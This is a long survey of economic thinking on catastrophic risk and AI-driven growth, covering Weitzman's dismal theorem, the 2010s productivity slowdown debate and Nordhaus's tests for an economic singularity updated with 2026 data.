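Economists who studied catastrophes were more willing to consider events that had never happened. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, argued for applying cost-benefit analysis to enormous but very unlikely disasters. He touched on the danger of machines escaping human control, but the disasters he analyzed in detail were asteroids, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism.

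The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took up Posner's idea of a catastrophe and asked what standard economic theory implies about preventing one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he concluded that the theory may put no limit on what society should pay to do so, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

The argument begins with what people can learn from limited experience. Suppose that some quantity, such as the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate, follows a bell curve. If scientists know how wide the curve is, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations on the bad side is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the width from ten observations, they must allow for the true curve being wider, and the chance of an outcome that far out, measured by the estimated width, rises to about 1 in 3,700. The resulting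 distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes it, because extreme events are too rare to provide much evidence of how likely they are.

Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the version he uses for his examples, an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable to people when their consumption halves, and 10,000 times as valuable when it falls by 99%. Its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

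The result then depends on whether, as disasters get more severe, their probability falls faster than the value of extra consumption rises. On a severity scale where each additional point divides consumption by about 2.7, going from 10 to 20 makes a disaster roughly 2,000 times less likely far out in the fat tail from the earlier example. But it makes an extra unit of consumption about 485 million times as valuable, so the more extreme a disaster is, the more it counts in the calculation. When Weitzman adds up all the possibilities, the value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

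Weitzman did not believe that society should pay an infinite amount to avoid catastrophe. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation in effect dies, and linked it to the extra consumption people would want in return for accepting a small risk of death. Economists estimate that a person would want roughly 1% more consumption to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, which implies a "value of life" of about 100 times consumption. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for civilisation. If it is 100, society should give up a third of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If it is 1,000, the figure Weitzman uses in his example, society should give up 83%, and if it is 10,000, 98%.

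Nordhaus, who had pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applied only under limited conditions. He expanded the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If zero consumption is infinitely bad, he pointed out, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, even one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them is ruinously expensive, so he proposed treating the loss of nearly everything as extremely but not infinitely bad.

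He thought the tail could be bounded too. Ice cores covering 400,000 years suggested that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by no more than about 12°C. He also collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that the worst ones were too rare for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. These national disasters are weak evidence about a global one, because a country ruined by war can still trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them, which would be impossible if every country collapsed together.

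Nordhaus also objects that the theorem measures how bad a risk is but contains no policy that governments could use to reduce it. If nobody can stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids should not affect how much governments spend on stopping smaller ones.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that Nordhaus used the same assumption about consumption in all his climate models. If a different assumption about near-total losses would change the answer so much, the results of those models were fragile too. Nordhaus was right that infinite willingness to pay is a product of the assumptions, but limiting the loss does not settle how much to spend, which can still range from a third of consumption to nearly all of it, depending on a number that nobody can measure.

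Weitzman's 2009 paper mentions AI only in passing, listing "runaway computer systems" among seven possible disasters that might be as bad as extreme climate change. The others are biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter), pandemics and nuclear proliferation. Weitzman admitted that perhaps "little more than raw intuition" made him think these seven were less critical than climate change, and he explained his view for only two of them. Genetically modified crops worried him less because evolution had already tried countless combinations of genes, and asteroids worried him less because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit. Neither reason applies to runaway computers, which have no evolutionary history and no past record from which to estimate their frequency. By his own reasoning, such limited knowledge should have made the risk harder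 to dismiss. Nordhaus mentioned AI even more briefly, giving "robotic enslavement" in his conclusion as an example of an exotic event.

### Why catastrophes cannot be priced one at a time

Weitzman had suggested that each of these dangers might deserve its own cost-benefit analysis. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that separate analyses can give the wrong answer when the risks are large. Their paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal.

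In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. If only one existed, people would give up as much as 33% of their consumption, now and at the future date, to prevent it. When both exist, people would give up 40% to prevent either one, because the other will leave them poorer and make any further loss more painful. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because paying to prevent the first leaves them with less to spend on the second.

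Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. Yet society does best by preventing only one, because once it has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of what remains, less than the 35% cost. Starting with the cheapest or most valuable project is not always best, either. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, the best policy is to prevent two and accept the third, even though the third would be the best choice if society could prevent only one.

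Martin and Pindyck then applied their method to seven risks: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. For each, they estimated how often it would occur, how much damage it would do and how much prevention would cost. They concluded that a moderately risk-averse society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. A more risk-averse society should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They called their numbers rough and noted that "there might be others" besides these seven risks.

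Martin and Pindyck's list of seven risks did not include AI. A lack of data cannot fully explain the omission, because the estimates for nuclear terrorism also relied on subjective judgement. By their argument, adding another large risk would make it more valuable to prevent each of the seven, and could change which were worth the cost of preventing. Economists did not begin to model extinction by AI until the 2020s.

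## The productivity slowdown debate of the 2010s

In the 2010s economists argued far more about why growth was so slow than about whether machines might speed it up. US labour productivity growth had more than halved in the middle of the previous decade, just before smartphones and cloud computing spread. Official figures for US business break that growth into the parts used in growth accounting, in percentage points a year:

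| Period | From TFP | From more capital per hour | From a more skilled workforce | Total labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

TFP accounts for about two thirds of the fall after 2005, and slower growth in capital per hour for nearly all the rest. The choice of years matters little. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray 2017) compared 1995–2004 with 2004–15 and also found a drop of 1.9 percentage points. The financial crisis of 2008 probably worsened the slowdown, but it cannot have started it, because productivity growth was already down to 1.1% in 2006.

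Growth had also been slow for most of the time since 1973. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported, as one hypothesis, that the economy had returned to its 1974–95 pace. If so, the boom around 2000 is the period that needs explaining.

### Had the great inventions run out?

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thought the boom was a one-time gain from installing computers. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the century after 1870 had brought inventions that could happen only once, including electric light, running water, the car and the aeroplane. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly sped up since. Gordon liked to ask people whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets. He also expected an ageing population, stalled progress in education,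 inequality and public debt to hold growth back.

Running water is worth more than Facebook in total, but growth depends on what each year adds, so the toilet question doesn't settle much. Gordon's forecasts also fell as slow growth continued. Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, forecast that labour productivity in the whole economy would grow 1.7% a year between 2007 and 2027. Four years later, Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, expected only 1.3% for the 25 to 40 years after 2007. Pessimists had made this kind of mistake before. Mokyr and colleagues recall that the economist Alvin Hansen feared in the late 1930s that innovation was exhausted, a decade before the fastest sustained growth of the century.

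Tyler Cowen of George Mason University offered a milder version in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that America had used up its "low-hanging fruit": free land, bright children who had never been to school, and the easy uses of the great inventions. He thought the internet gave people a lot of enjoyment but produced little revenue and few jobs. He expected growth to recover eventually.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, took the other side in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argued that computers were starting to multiply mental power as steam engines had multiplied muscle power. They saw past inventions as building blocks for new ones rather than as easy gains already used up. The navigation app Waze, for example, combines satellite positioning, phones and social networks, and each new component makes more combinations possible.

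They also had a historical explanation for the delay. Many factories initially adopted electricity by replacing one large steam engine with one large motor and leaving everything else in place. The big gains came decades later, when firms gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and productivity growth picked up about a decade later.

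Past delays could not show whether the next one would end the same way, and even the optimists' own calculations implied that a recovery would require large gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) used self-driving vehicles as an example. The United States had about 3.5 million drivers among 122 million private employees outside farming. If automation let 1.5 million drivers do the same work, the economy could produce the same output with 120 million people, raising output per worker by 1.7%. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Reversing the slowdown would take about ten changes of that size at once. They also found that productivity growth in one decade is almost no help in predicting growth in the next, which is a problem for anyone extrapolating from the 2010s, including Gordon.

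### The missing output

Perhaps the slowdown was an illusion. GDP leaves out most of the benefit people get from free services such as search engines, maps and Wikipedia, so output might have kept growing in ways statisticians could not measure.

Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested this idea in a 2017 article, *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, by calculating how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the slowdown. By his figures, labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year before the slowdown and 1.3% after it. If the earlier rate had continued for nearly eleven more years, the economy would have been about 17%, or roughly $3 trillion, larger in 2015. Published estimates of the internet's value to its users fell far short of that.

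He also pointed out that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology. If the hidden output came from the industries that make computers, software and internet services, their true growth must have been several times the measured rate.

To explain the slowdown, mismeasurement would also have to have become much worse after 2004. Statisticians have always struggled to value new products, from antibiotics to air conditioning, and an error of constant size would lower measured growth equally before and after that year. Free services clearly provide benefits that GDP does not capture, but few economists now think these explain most of the slowdown.

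### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied the supply of new ideas. Their *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, circulated from 2017 and published in 2020, treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The rate held fairly steady from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain it, counting researchers as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. With the original number of researchers, one doubling in 2014 would have taken about 36 years. This means research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year. The paper also reports falling research productivity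 in crop yields and medicine, and for the US economy as a whole it estimates a 41-fold fall since the 1930s, or about 5% a year.

This was much broader evidence for Jones's 1995 argument that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. The decline in research productivity does not explain the timing of the slowdown so well. It began decades earlier and continued during the boom, so something else must have changed around 2004. The result also depends on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress, which is right for a theory of percentage growth, even though a doubling in 2014 added billions of transistors to a chip and one in 1971 added a few thousand.

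### The productivity J-curve

Syverson rejected the idea that free apps explained the slowdown, but with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock he developed a different argument about measurement, based on investment. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and reorganise departments. This work costs money and creates something of lasting value, just as building an office does. National accounts count the office as output but mostly omit the reorganisation.

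A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around a new technology. In year 4 they return to their old jobs, and everyone produces 15% more than at the start.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of reorganisation, at cost | Measured output per worker | Output per worker with reorganisation included |
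|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $9m | $1m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $11.5m | $0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and later jumps by 28%, while true output per worker never falls and rises by only 15%. A graph of measured productivity is roughly J-shaped. Measured TFP is also too high in the later years. The firm has built up $2 million of organisational capital, and if its owners need 25% a year to cover wear and a normal return, $0.5 million of the extra $1.5 million is the payoff on that investment. Statisticians who cannot see the investment attribute the full $1.5 million to TFP.

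Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, applied this to the United States. They estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once the hidden investment that went with computers and software is included. But the gap was already 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to an earlier version of the paper, so it widened by only about 0.3 points a year during the slowdown, when TFP growth was 1.3 points lower than before. The J-curve therefore leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

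The productivity J-curve is also hard to test while it is happening. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, writes that measured productivity can be too low for well over a decade, so slow growth does not prove that a new technology is failing. But growth would also be slow if firms were wasting their money. In Bruegel's *The coming productivity boom* (2021), Brynjolfsson and Georgios Petropoulos argued that most rich countries were just passing the lowest point of the curve, and that a 5.4% annualised rise in US productivity in the first quarter of that year was more than a blip. Most of the pandemic's effect on productivity turned out to be temporary, and Syverson attributes it mainly to changes in who was working and how intensively firms were using their capacity.

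### Forty-seven percent of jobs

While economists debated slow growth, the most widely quoted figure on automation implied rapid change. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to judge whether computers could completely take over each of 70 occupations. They then fitted a statistical model relating these judgments to nine characteristics of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed occupations above 70% as "high risk". The estimate was 94% for accountants and about 4% for writers.

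The 47% estimate's main weakness was treating everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Many bookkeepers, for instance, also deal with customers or train colleagues. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks, and estimated in 2016 that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. A 2018 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put 14% of jobs across 32 countries at high risk, with another 32% likely to change substantially. The gap between 47% and 9% overstates the disagreement, because the task-based method moved many jobs from just above the 70% threshold to below it.

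Frey and Osborne's 47% figure was an estimate of the share of US jobs that computers might be able to do, but many news reports treated it as a forecast of job losses. By early 2020 US unemployment was 3.5%, and the 47% figure had become a standard example of an automation scare. Economists had good reason to distrust the next headline number, but less reason to conclude that machines would stay within the limits Frey and Osborne had drawn. Frey and Osborne had expected work that required originality and persuasion to be hard to automate, yet language models could write long before robots could do most manual jobs.

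Frey himself now stresses how little the economy has changed. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he says the world would be lucky if AI matched even the short boom around 2000.

### The bet

Brynjolfsson made a public bet with Gordon that US productivity in private nonfarm business would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity. The threshold looked demanding because Gordon and Sayed (2024) put growth in 2010–19 at 1.1% a year, the slowest of any decade in recorded US history.

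Brynjolfsson is well ahead in his bet with Gordon. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Gordon can now win only if growth averages less than about 1% a year over the remaining 13 quarters, which would be slower than in the 2010s. The staffing company Kelly Services quotes him as saying he is "clearly going to lose".

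But Brynjolfsson could win the bet without being right about AI, because it was about the rate of productivity growth, not its cause. Growth of 2.2% only matches the average since 1947. The pickup began when spending on AI was still small, which is one reason Syverson doubts that AI alone started it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. On Brynjolfsson's side, Rock suggests in McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) that the gains come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up in the data. Gordon's loss still counts against his forecast that the slow growth of the 2010s would last for decades.

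### Waiting for the data

Many economists came out of this decade with the rule of thumb that they should discount technologists' promises until the effects appeared in the data. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, echoed Solow when he wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026). Even economists impressed by the technology apply a discount. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider 4 to 5% growth a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more.

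The rule works well when a technology produces benefits only after millions of firms have changed how they operate. Engineers can see what a machine does in a demonstration, but they have no special knowledge of how long a hospital or an insurance company will take to reorganise, and many have something to sell. Waiting also does little harm if the change is gradual, because governments and workers can adjust as it happens.

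The rule works badly if AI can redesign a firm's procedures and train its staff, because the delay it relies on would then shrink. Productivity figures are also too noisy to reveal a small effect that is growing fast. Annual growth was 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, and the latest revision changed two of those figures by 0.2 points. Suppose AI adds 0.1 points to growth in one year and its contribution doubles every year after that. It would add 0.8 points in the fourth year, which could still pass for ordinary variation, and 6.4 points in the seventh. An economist who waited for a clear signal in the fifth year would have about two years' notice of the fastest growth in US history. Productivity data cannot establish whether AI's contribution will double like this. To find out early, economists would have to study what the systems can do and how quickly firms are handing work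 over to them.

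## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity, 2015 to 2021

In September 2015, while most economists were arguing about slow growth, Nordhaus circulated the first draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He revised it in January 2017 and published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, three years after sharing the Nobel Prize with Romer. The paper was an early attempt by a leading economist to test the idea of an economic singularity with data. Nordhaus hoped economists would use his tests to keep "a running scoreboard" on whether growth was stagnating or accelerating.

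Computer scientists who expected a singularity mostly extrapolated the speed of chips. Nordhaus objected that the economic effect of an input depends on how much people spend on it. If computing grows by 50% a year but makes up only 2% of firms' costs, it adds about one percentage point to output growth. Cheaper computing can speed up the economy's growth only if computing's share of spending or costs rises, which requires an elasticity of substitution above one between computing and other goods or inputs.

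Information's share can rise because consumers buy more of it or because firms use more of it in production. Only greater use in production can bring unbounded growth, since machines can help make more machines.

### What consumers buy

Nordhaus tested the consumer side with official US data on 89 categories of spending, from owner-occupied housing to food provided on farms. He compared the change in each category's relative price with the change in its share of spending.

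Between 1929 and 2012, categories that got cheaper tended to lose share of spending. A category that started with 10% of spending and became 10% cheaper relative to other goods would typically have ended with about 9.5%, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.56. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, because fast-improving and slow-improving industries had kept similar shares of spending for two decades.

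The result is weaker than it looks because the comparison for the full period covers only 48 categories, and most of the evidence for inelastic demand comes from 1948 to 1969. Between 1990 and 2013, categories that got cheaper gained a little share, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nordhaus also looked separately at six categories of information technology between 1990 and 2012. All six became cheaper relative to other goods, but three gained share and three lost it. Information equipment gained share as its relative price fell by 21% a year, while video equipment lost share as its relative price fell by 11% a year. He found no consistent sign of elastic demand.

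### How growth accelerates in the model

The production side of the model has a single good, which people can consume or use as capital. In the simulation, the number of workers is fixed and technology makes each unit of capital 10% more effective every year. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. With labour fixed, the growth accounting equation becomes

growth in output = capital's share × (10% + growth in the amount of capital)

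If the elasticity were exactly one, capital's share would never change. With a share of one third, capital and output would both settle at 5% growth a year, since a third of 15% (10% plus 5%) is 5%.

With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more plentiful. Each 32-fold increase in effective capital per worker doubles the ratio of capital's income to labour's income. If capital starts with a third of all income, its share rises to half after the first increase, two thirds after the second and four fifths after the third. If effective capital grows by 15% a year, with 10 percentage points from better technology and 5 from additional machines, the three increases take about 74 years.

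In Nordhaus's simulation, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Output growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. By the equation above, capital must then be growing by about 15% a year, because 0.8 × (10% + 15%) = 20%.

Capital grows at an increasing rate because people invest a constant share of output, and output rises faster than the stock of machines. Suppose machines do practically all the work, each unit of capital produces one unit of output a year, people invest 20% of output, and technology improves by a steady 10% a year. Ignoring wear and tear, capital grows by 20% a year and output by 30%. Ten years later, each unit of capital produces 2.7 times as much, so investing the same 20% of output makes capital grow by 54% a year and output by 64%. After another ten years, output grows by 158% a year.

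Workers' share of income approaches zero in this simulation, but their wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80 because each worker has ever more capital to work with. But if machines can replace some workers perfectly, the wages of those workers fall along with the price of machines. Nordhaus compares them to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add long columns of figures in their heads and whose skill became worthless when mechanical calculators arrived.

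The date of the singularity is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. If effective capital grew by 15% a year, an elasticity of 2 would raise capital's share from a third to four-fifths in about 30 years. With an elasticity of 1.1, the same rise would take more than 160 years. With an elasticity below one, capital's share would shrink and growth would fade.

Output in Nordhaus's model is finite at every date, even when growth is fastest. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticises him for not distinguishing this kind of singularity from one in which output becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the two kinds of model imply very different amounts of warning.

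Nordhaus doubted that shortages of energy or materials would necessarily stop the acceleration. The energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Computing is an unusually favourable example, though, because the savings in making steel or food have been far smaller.

### The six tests

For his forecasts, Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. The 2017 version has six tests of whether the US economy was heading toward that point.

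| Test | What a coming singularity predicts | What the data showed | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitution | Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Nordhaus's estimates for 1948–2014 ranged from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous | None |
| 2. Productivity | Growth speeds up | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Fail | None |
| 3. Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Pass | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
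| 4. Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Fail | None |
| 5. Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Pass | More than 100 years away |
| 6. Hidden progress | Productivity surges in industries that use information technology | No general acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | Fail | None |

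The two dates come from simple extrapolation. Capital's share of income was around 40% in 2015, and if it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 85 years. The share of information capital (information-processing equipment plus intellectual property such as software and research) rose by about 1.5% a year between 1960 and 2012. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2150.

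The substitution test matters most, but its result is the least informative. Other economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour ranged from 0.7 for US manufacturing to about 1.25 across many countries. In Nordhaus's model, the lower value leads to stagnation and the higher one to a singularity within a lifetime. His own estimates were above one if he assumed technology had helped capital and labour equally, and below one if he allowed for a steady trend in favour of one of them. He concluded that "the data speak softly if at all" on this question.

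Nordhaus also tried to estimate how easily information capital replaces other kinds of capital. The elasticity of substitution was above one for 1929–2015 as a whole, but only about 0.6 for computers after 2000. Computers were still getting cheaper, but firms were not buying enough additional computers to maintain computers' share of the capital stock.

The rise in capital's share of income may not reflect automation either. Nordhaus admitted that economists did not understand its causes well and that some suspected housing or errors in the data. The share also measures capital's contribution to production only if markets are competitive. A firm that raises its prices because it has few rivals increases capital's share without using more machines.

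The hidden-progress test was a reply to people in Silicon Valley, such as Google's chief economist Hal Varian, who thought official statistics were missing a productivity boom. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline appears to carry more passengers with the same inputs, so its measured TFP rises quickly. Nordhaus looked for such surges and found rapid TFP growth only in the industry that makes computers and electronics, where it had slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% after.

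This test cannot detect errors in goods that consumers buy directly, so Nordhaus estimated those separately. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. He calculated that underestimating productivity growth in this category by 10% a year, which he considered "surely an upper bound", would lower measured growth by only 0.025 percentage points. That appears to be an arithmetic slip, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 percentage points. The larger figure would account for a small but noticeable part of the productivity slowdown.

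The list of tests changed between versions. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, discussed a list that included wage growth and the price of capital goods. Their discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reported that wage growth was slowing instead of accelerating and that capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly.

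Much of the evidence was already old when the final version came out. The data files that Nordhaus (2021) deposited with it include a capital-stock spreadsheet that he last changed in June 2014. The published conclusion about information capital therefore rests on data from before almost all of the deep learning boom.

### Could a singularity arrive without passing the tests?

Robin Hanson, whose own model of machine workers dated from 1998, responded to Nordhaus's first draft in a blog post called *Failed Singularity Model*. He accepted that the data contradicted most of the predictions of Nordhaus's model, but pointed out that it was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". He thought Nordhaus had set a good standard for later work, and challenged readers to find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

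The amount of warning Nordhaus's tests would give depends on the choice of model, as Hanson's 1998 model shows. In its basic version, the income shares of labour and capital stay constant until machine workers become cheaper than people and growth jumps, so an economist applying the tests would see no rise in capital's share beforehand. In the version where computers take over one type of job after another, there would be some warning, but perhaps only a few years.

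*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model that challenges the substitution test. In the model, machines can completely replace people in any automated task, but the tasks still depend on each other, so capital and labour can be complements at any given moment, with a measured elasticity below one. As the economy accumulates data and capital, machines take over more tasks until labour hardly matters, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If the economy works this way, an elasticity of 0.7 today does not rule out a singularity, because the estimate describes only the present division of tasks.

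The projected dates have a similar weakness, because they depend on change over the next century resembling the change since 1960 or 2000, when computers mostly helped people with their work. Nordhaus gave an example of why this might be wrong. Reducing an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. An economist can infer very little from the first change about when the second will happen.

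The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research. In the model, technology improves by 10% a year whether machines do none of the work or nearly all of it. Nordhaus knew about growth models in which research could cause an explosion, but he put them aside to concentrate on substitution. He also wrote that superintelligent machines could take over the work of automating jobs, and might automate them faster than people invented new ones. He called this highly speculative and did not include it in the tests.

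Safety researchers have treated this omission as important. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, accepts Nordhaus's estimate of a century or more as evidence against rapid growth. It then gives the opposing argument that AI could automate research and create a feedback loop in new ideas. Trends in the capital stock before 2015 could not have tested that argument, because machines were doing little research on their own.

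The best defence of the tests is that an economic singularity has to show up in economic data at some point. Firms that replace workers with machines have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. If AI transformed production, information capital would become a much larger part of the capital stock and more income would go to its owners, whichever model was right. The tests may give little warning of such a change, but they can show that a claim that it has already happened is false.

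Contrary to a common assumption, a machine's speed is not enough to predict its effect on the economy. In 2017 supercomputers seemed about to reach 10^18 calculations per second, which Nordhaus cited as an estimate of the human brain's capacity. In 2022 a machine on the standard public ranking passed that speed for the first time, and economic growth hardly changed.

One participant in the forum discussion, who saw a meaningful chance of a singularity soon, still found the tests partly persuasive. The participant argued that periods of fast or slow acceleration tend to last, so several decades of relative stagnation should push back the expected date by at least 20 to 40 years. On economic evidence alone, the participant put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but thought Nordhaus had relied on a small amount of short-term data and an "opinionated model". Both judgements are reasonable,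 because the tests are decent evidence about where existing trends lead but poor evidence about the chance that something breaks them.

Nordhaus wrote that the displacement of workers was far off and would "flash warning signals" in the data, so he expected people to have time to prepare. But he also discussed dangers that none of his six tests measures and that might arrive before growth reached 20% a year, including autonomous weapons and an arms race between superintelligent powers. He counted the machines among the possible adversaries, and thought it would be "super-naïve" to rely on built-in rules against harming people, because one unethical designer could leave them out.

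### The scoreboard in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Erik Brynjolfsson's research group, keeps a running scoreboard called *Tracking the economic singularity*. It follows 12 indicators, including versions of three of Nordhaus's tests. In its update of July 1, 2026, the Lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation". The following update combines the Lab's results with official figures.

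| Test | Latest evidence | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitution | Consistent, timely estimates are hard to produce | Still ambiguous |
| 2. Productivity | Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019; TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025 | Still fails, but less clearly |
| 3. Capital's share of income | Income not going to labour reached a record 47.2% in the second quarter of 2026 | Still passes |
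| 4. Capital relative to output | Economists disagree about which direction the ratio should move | No longer a useful test |
| 5. Information capital | Information equipment has regained its share of the early 2000s; software and research are still gaining | Passes more clearly |
| 6. Hidden progress | TFP growth of 0.8% across business leaves little room for a widespread surge | Probably still fails |

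The Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it expects each unit of capital to produce more and more in an economy driven by machines, which would make the ratio fall. Nordhaus's own equations support this objection, since output per unit of capital rises by 10% a year in his model once machines do nearly everything. Before then, the ratio can rise only if statisticians count a better machine as more capital, so the test's result depends on how well they adjust for quality.

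Productivity is the most disputed of the six tests. Ma (2026) reported in February, in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, that Brynjolfsson saw a takeoff after productivity growth had doubled in 2025. Official figures now show that productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and Brynjolfsson's own Lab finds no break from recent levels. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the pickup since 2019 has only returned growth to its long-run average, whereas Nordhaus's model predicts growth that keeps rising.

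The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. Its *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent growth to 2009, when productivity rose because firms cut labour faster than output fell. Output has grown by 2.5% a year since 2019, far below the roughly 5% a year of the late 1990s. But the comparison with 2009 is only partly right, because hours worked have risen by 0.4% a year since 2019 rather than fallen.

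Wages, which were in the earlier list of tests, do not support the model. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, whereas workers in the simulation get larger raises every year.

By Nordhaus's method, capital's record share has not brought the singularity any closer. Starting from 47.2% and rising by 0.42 to 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach 80% between about 2096 and 2104, close to his original date. Some of the latest increase comes from unusually high profits. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% over the year, but this figure does not distinguish profits due to automation from those due to higher prices.

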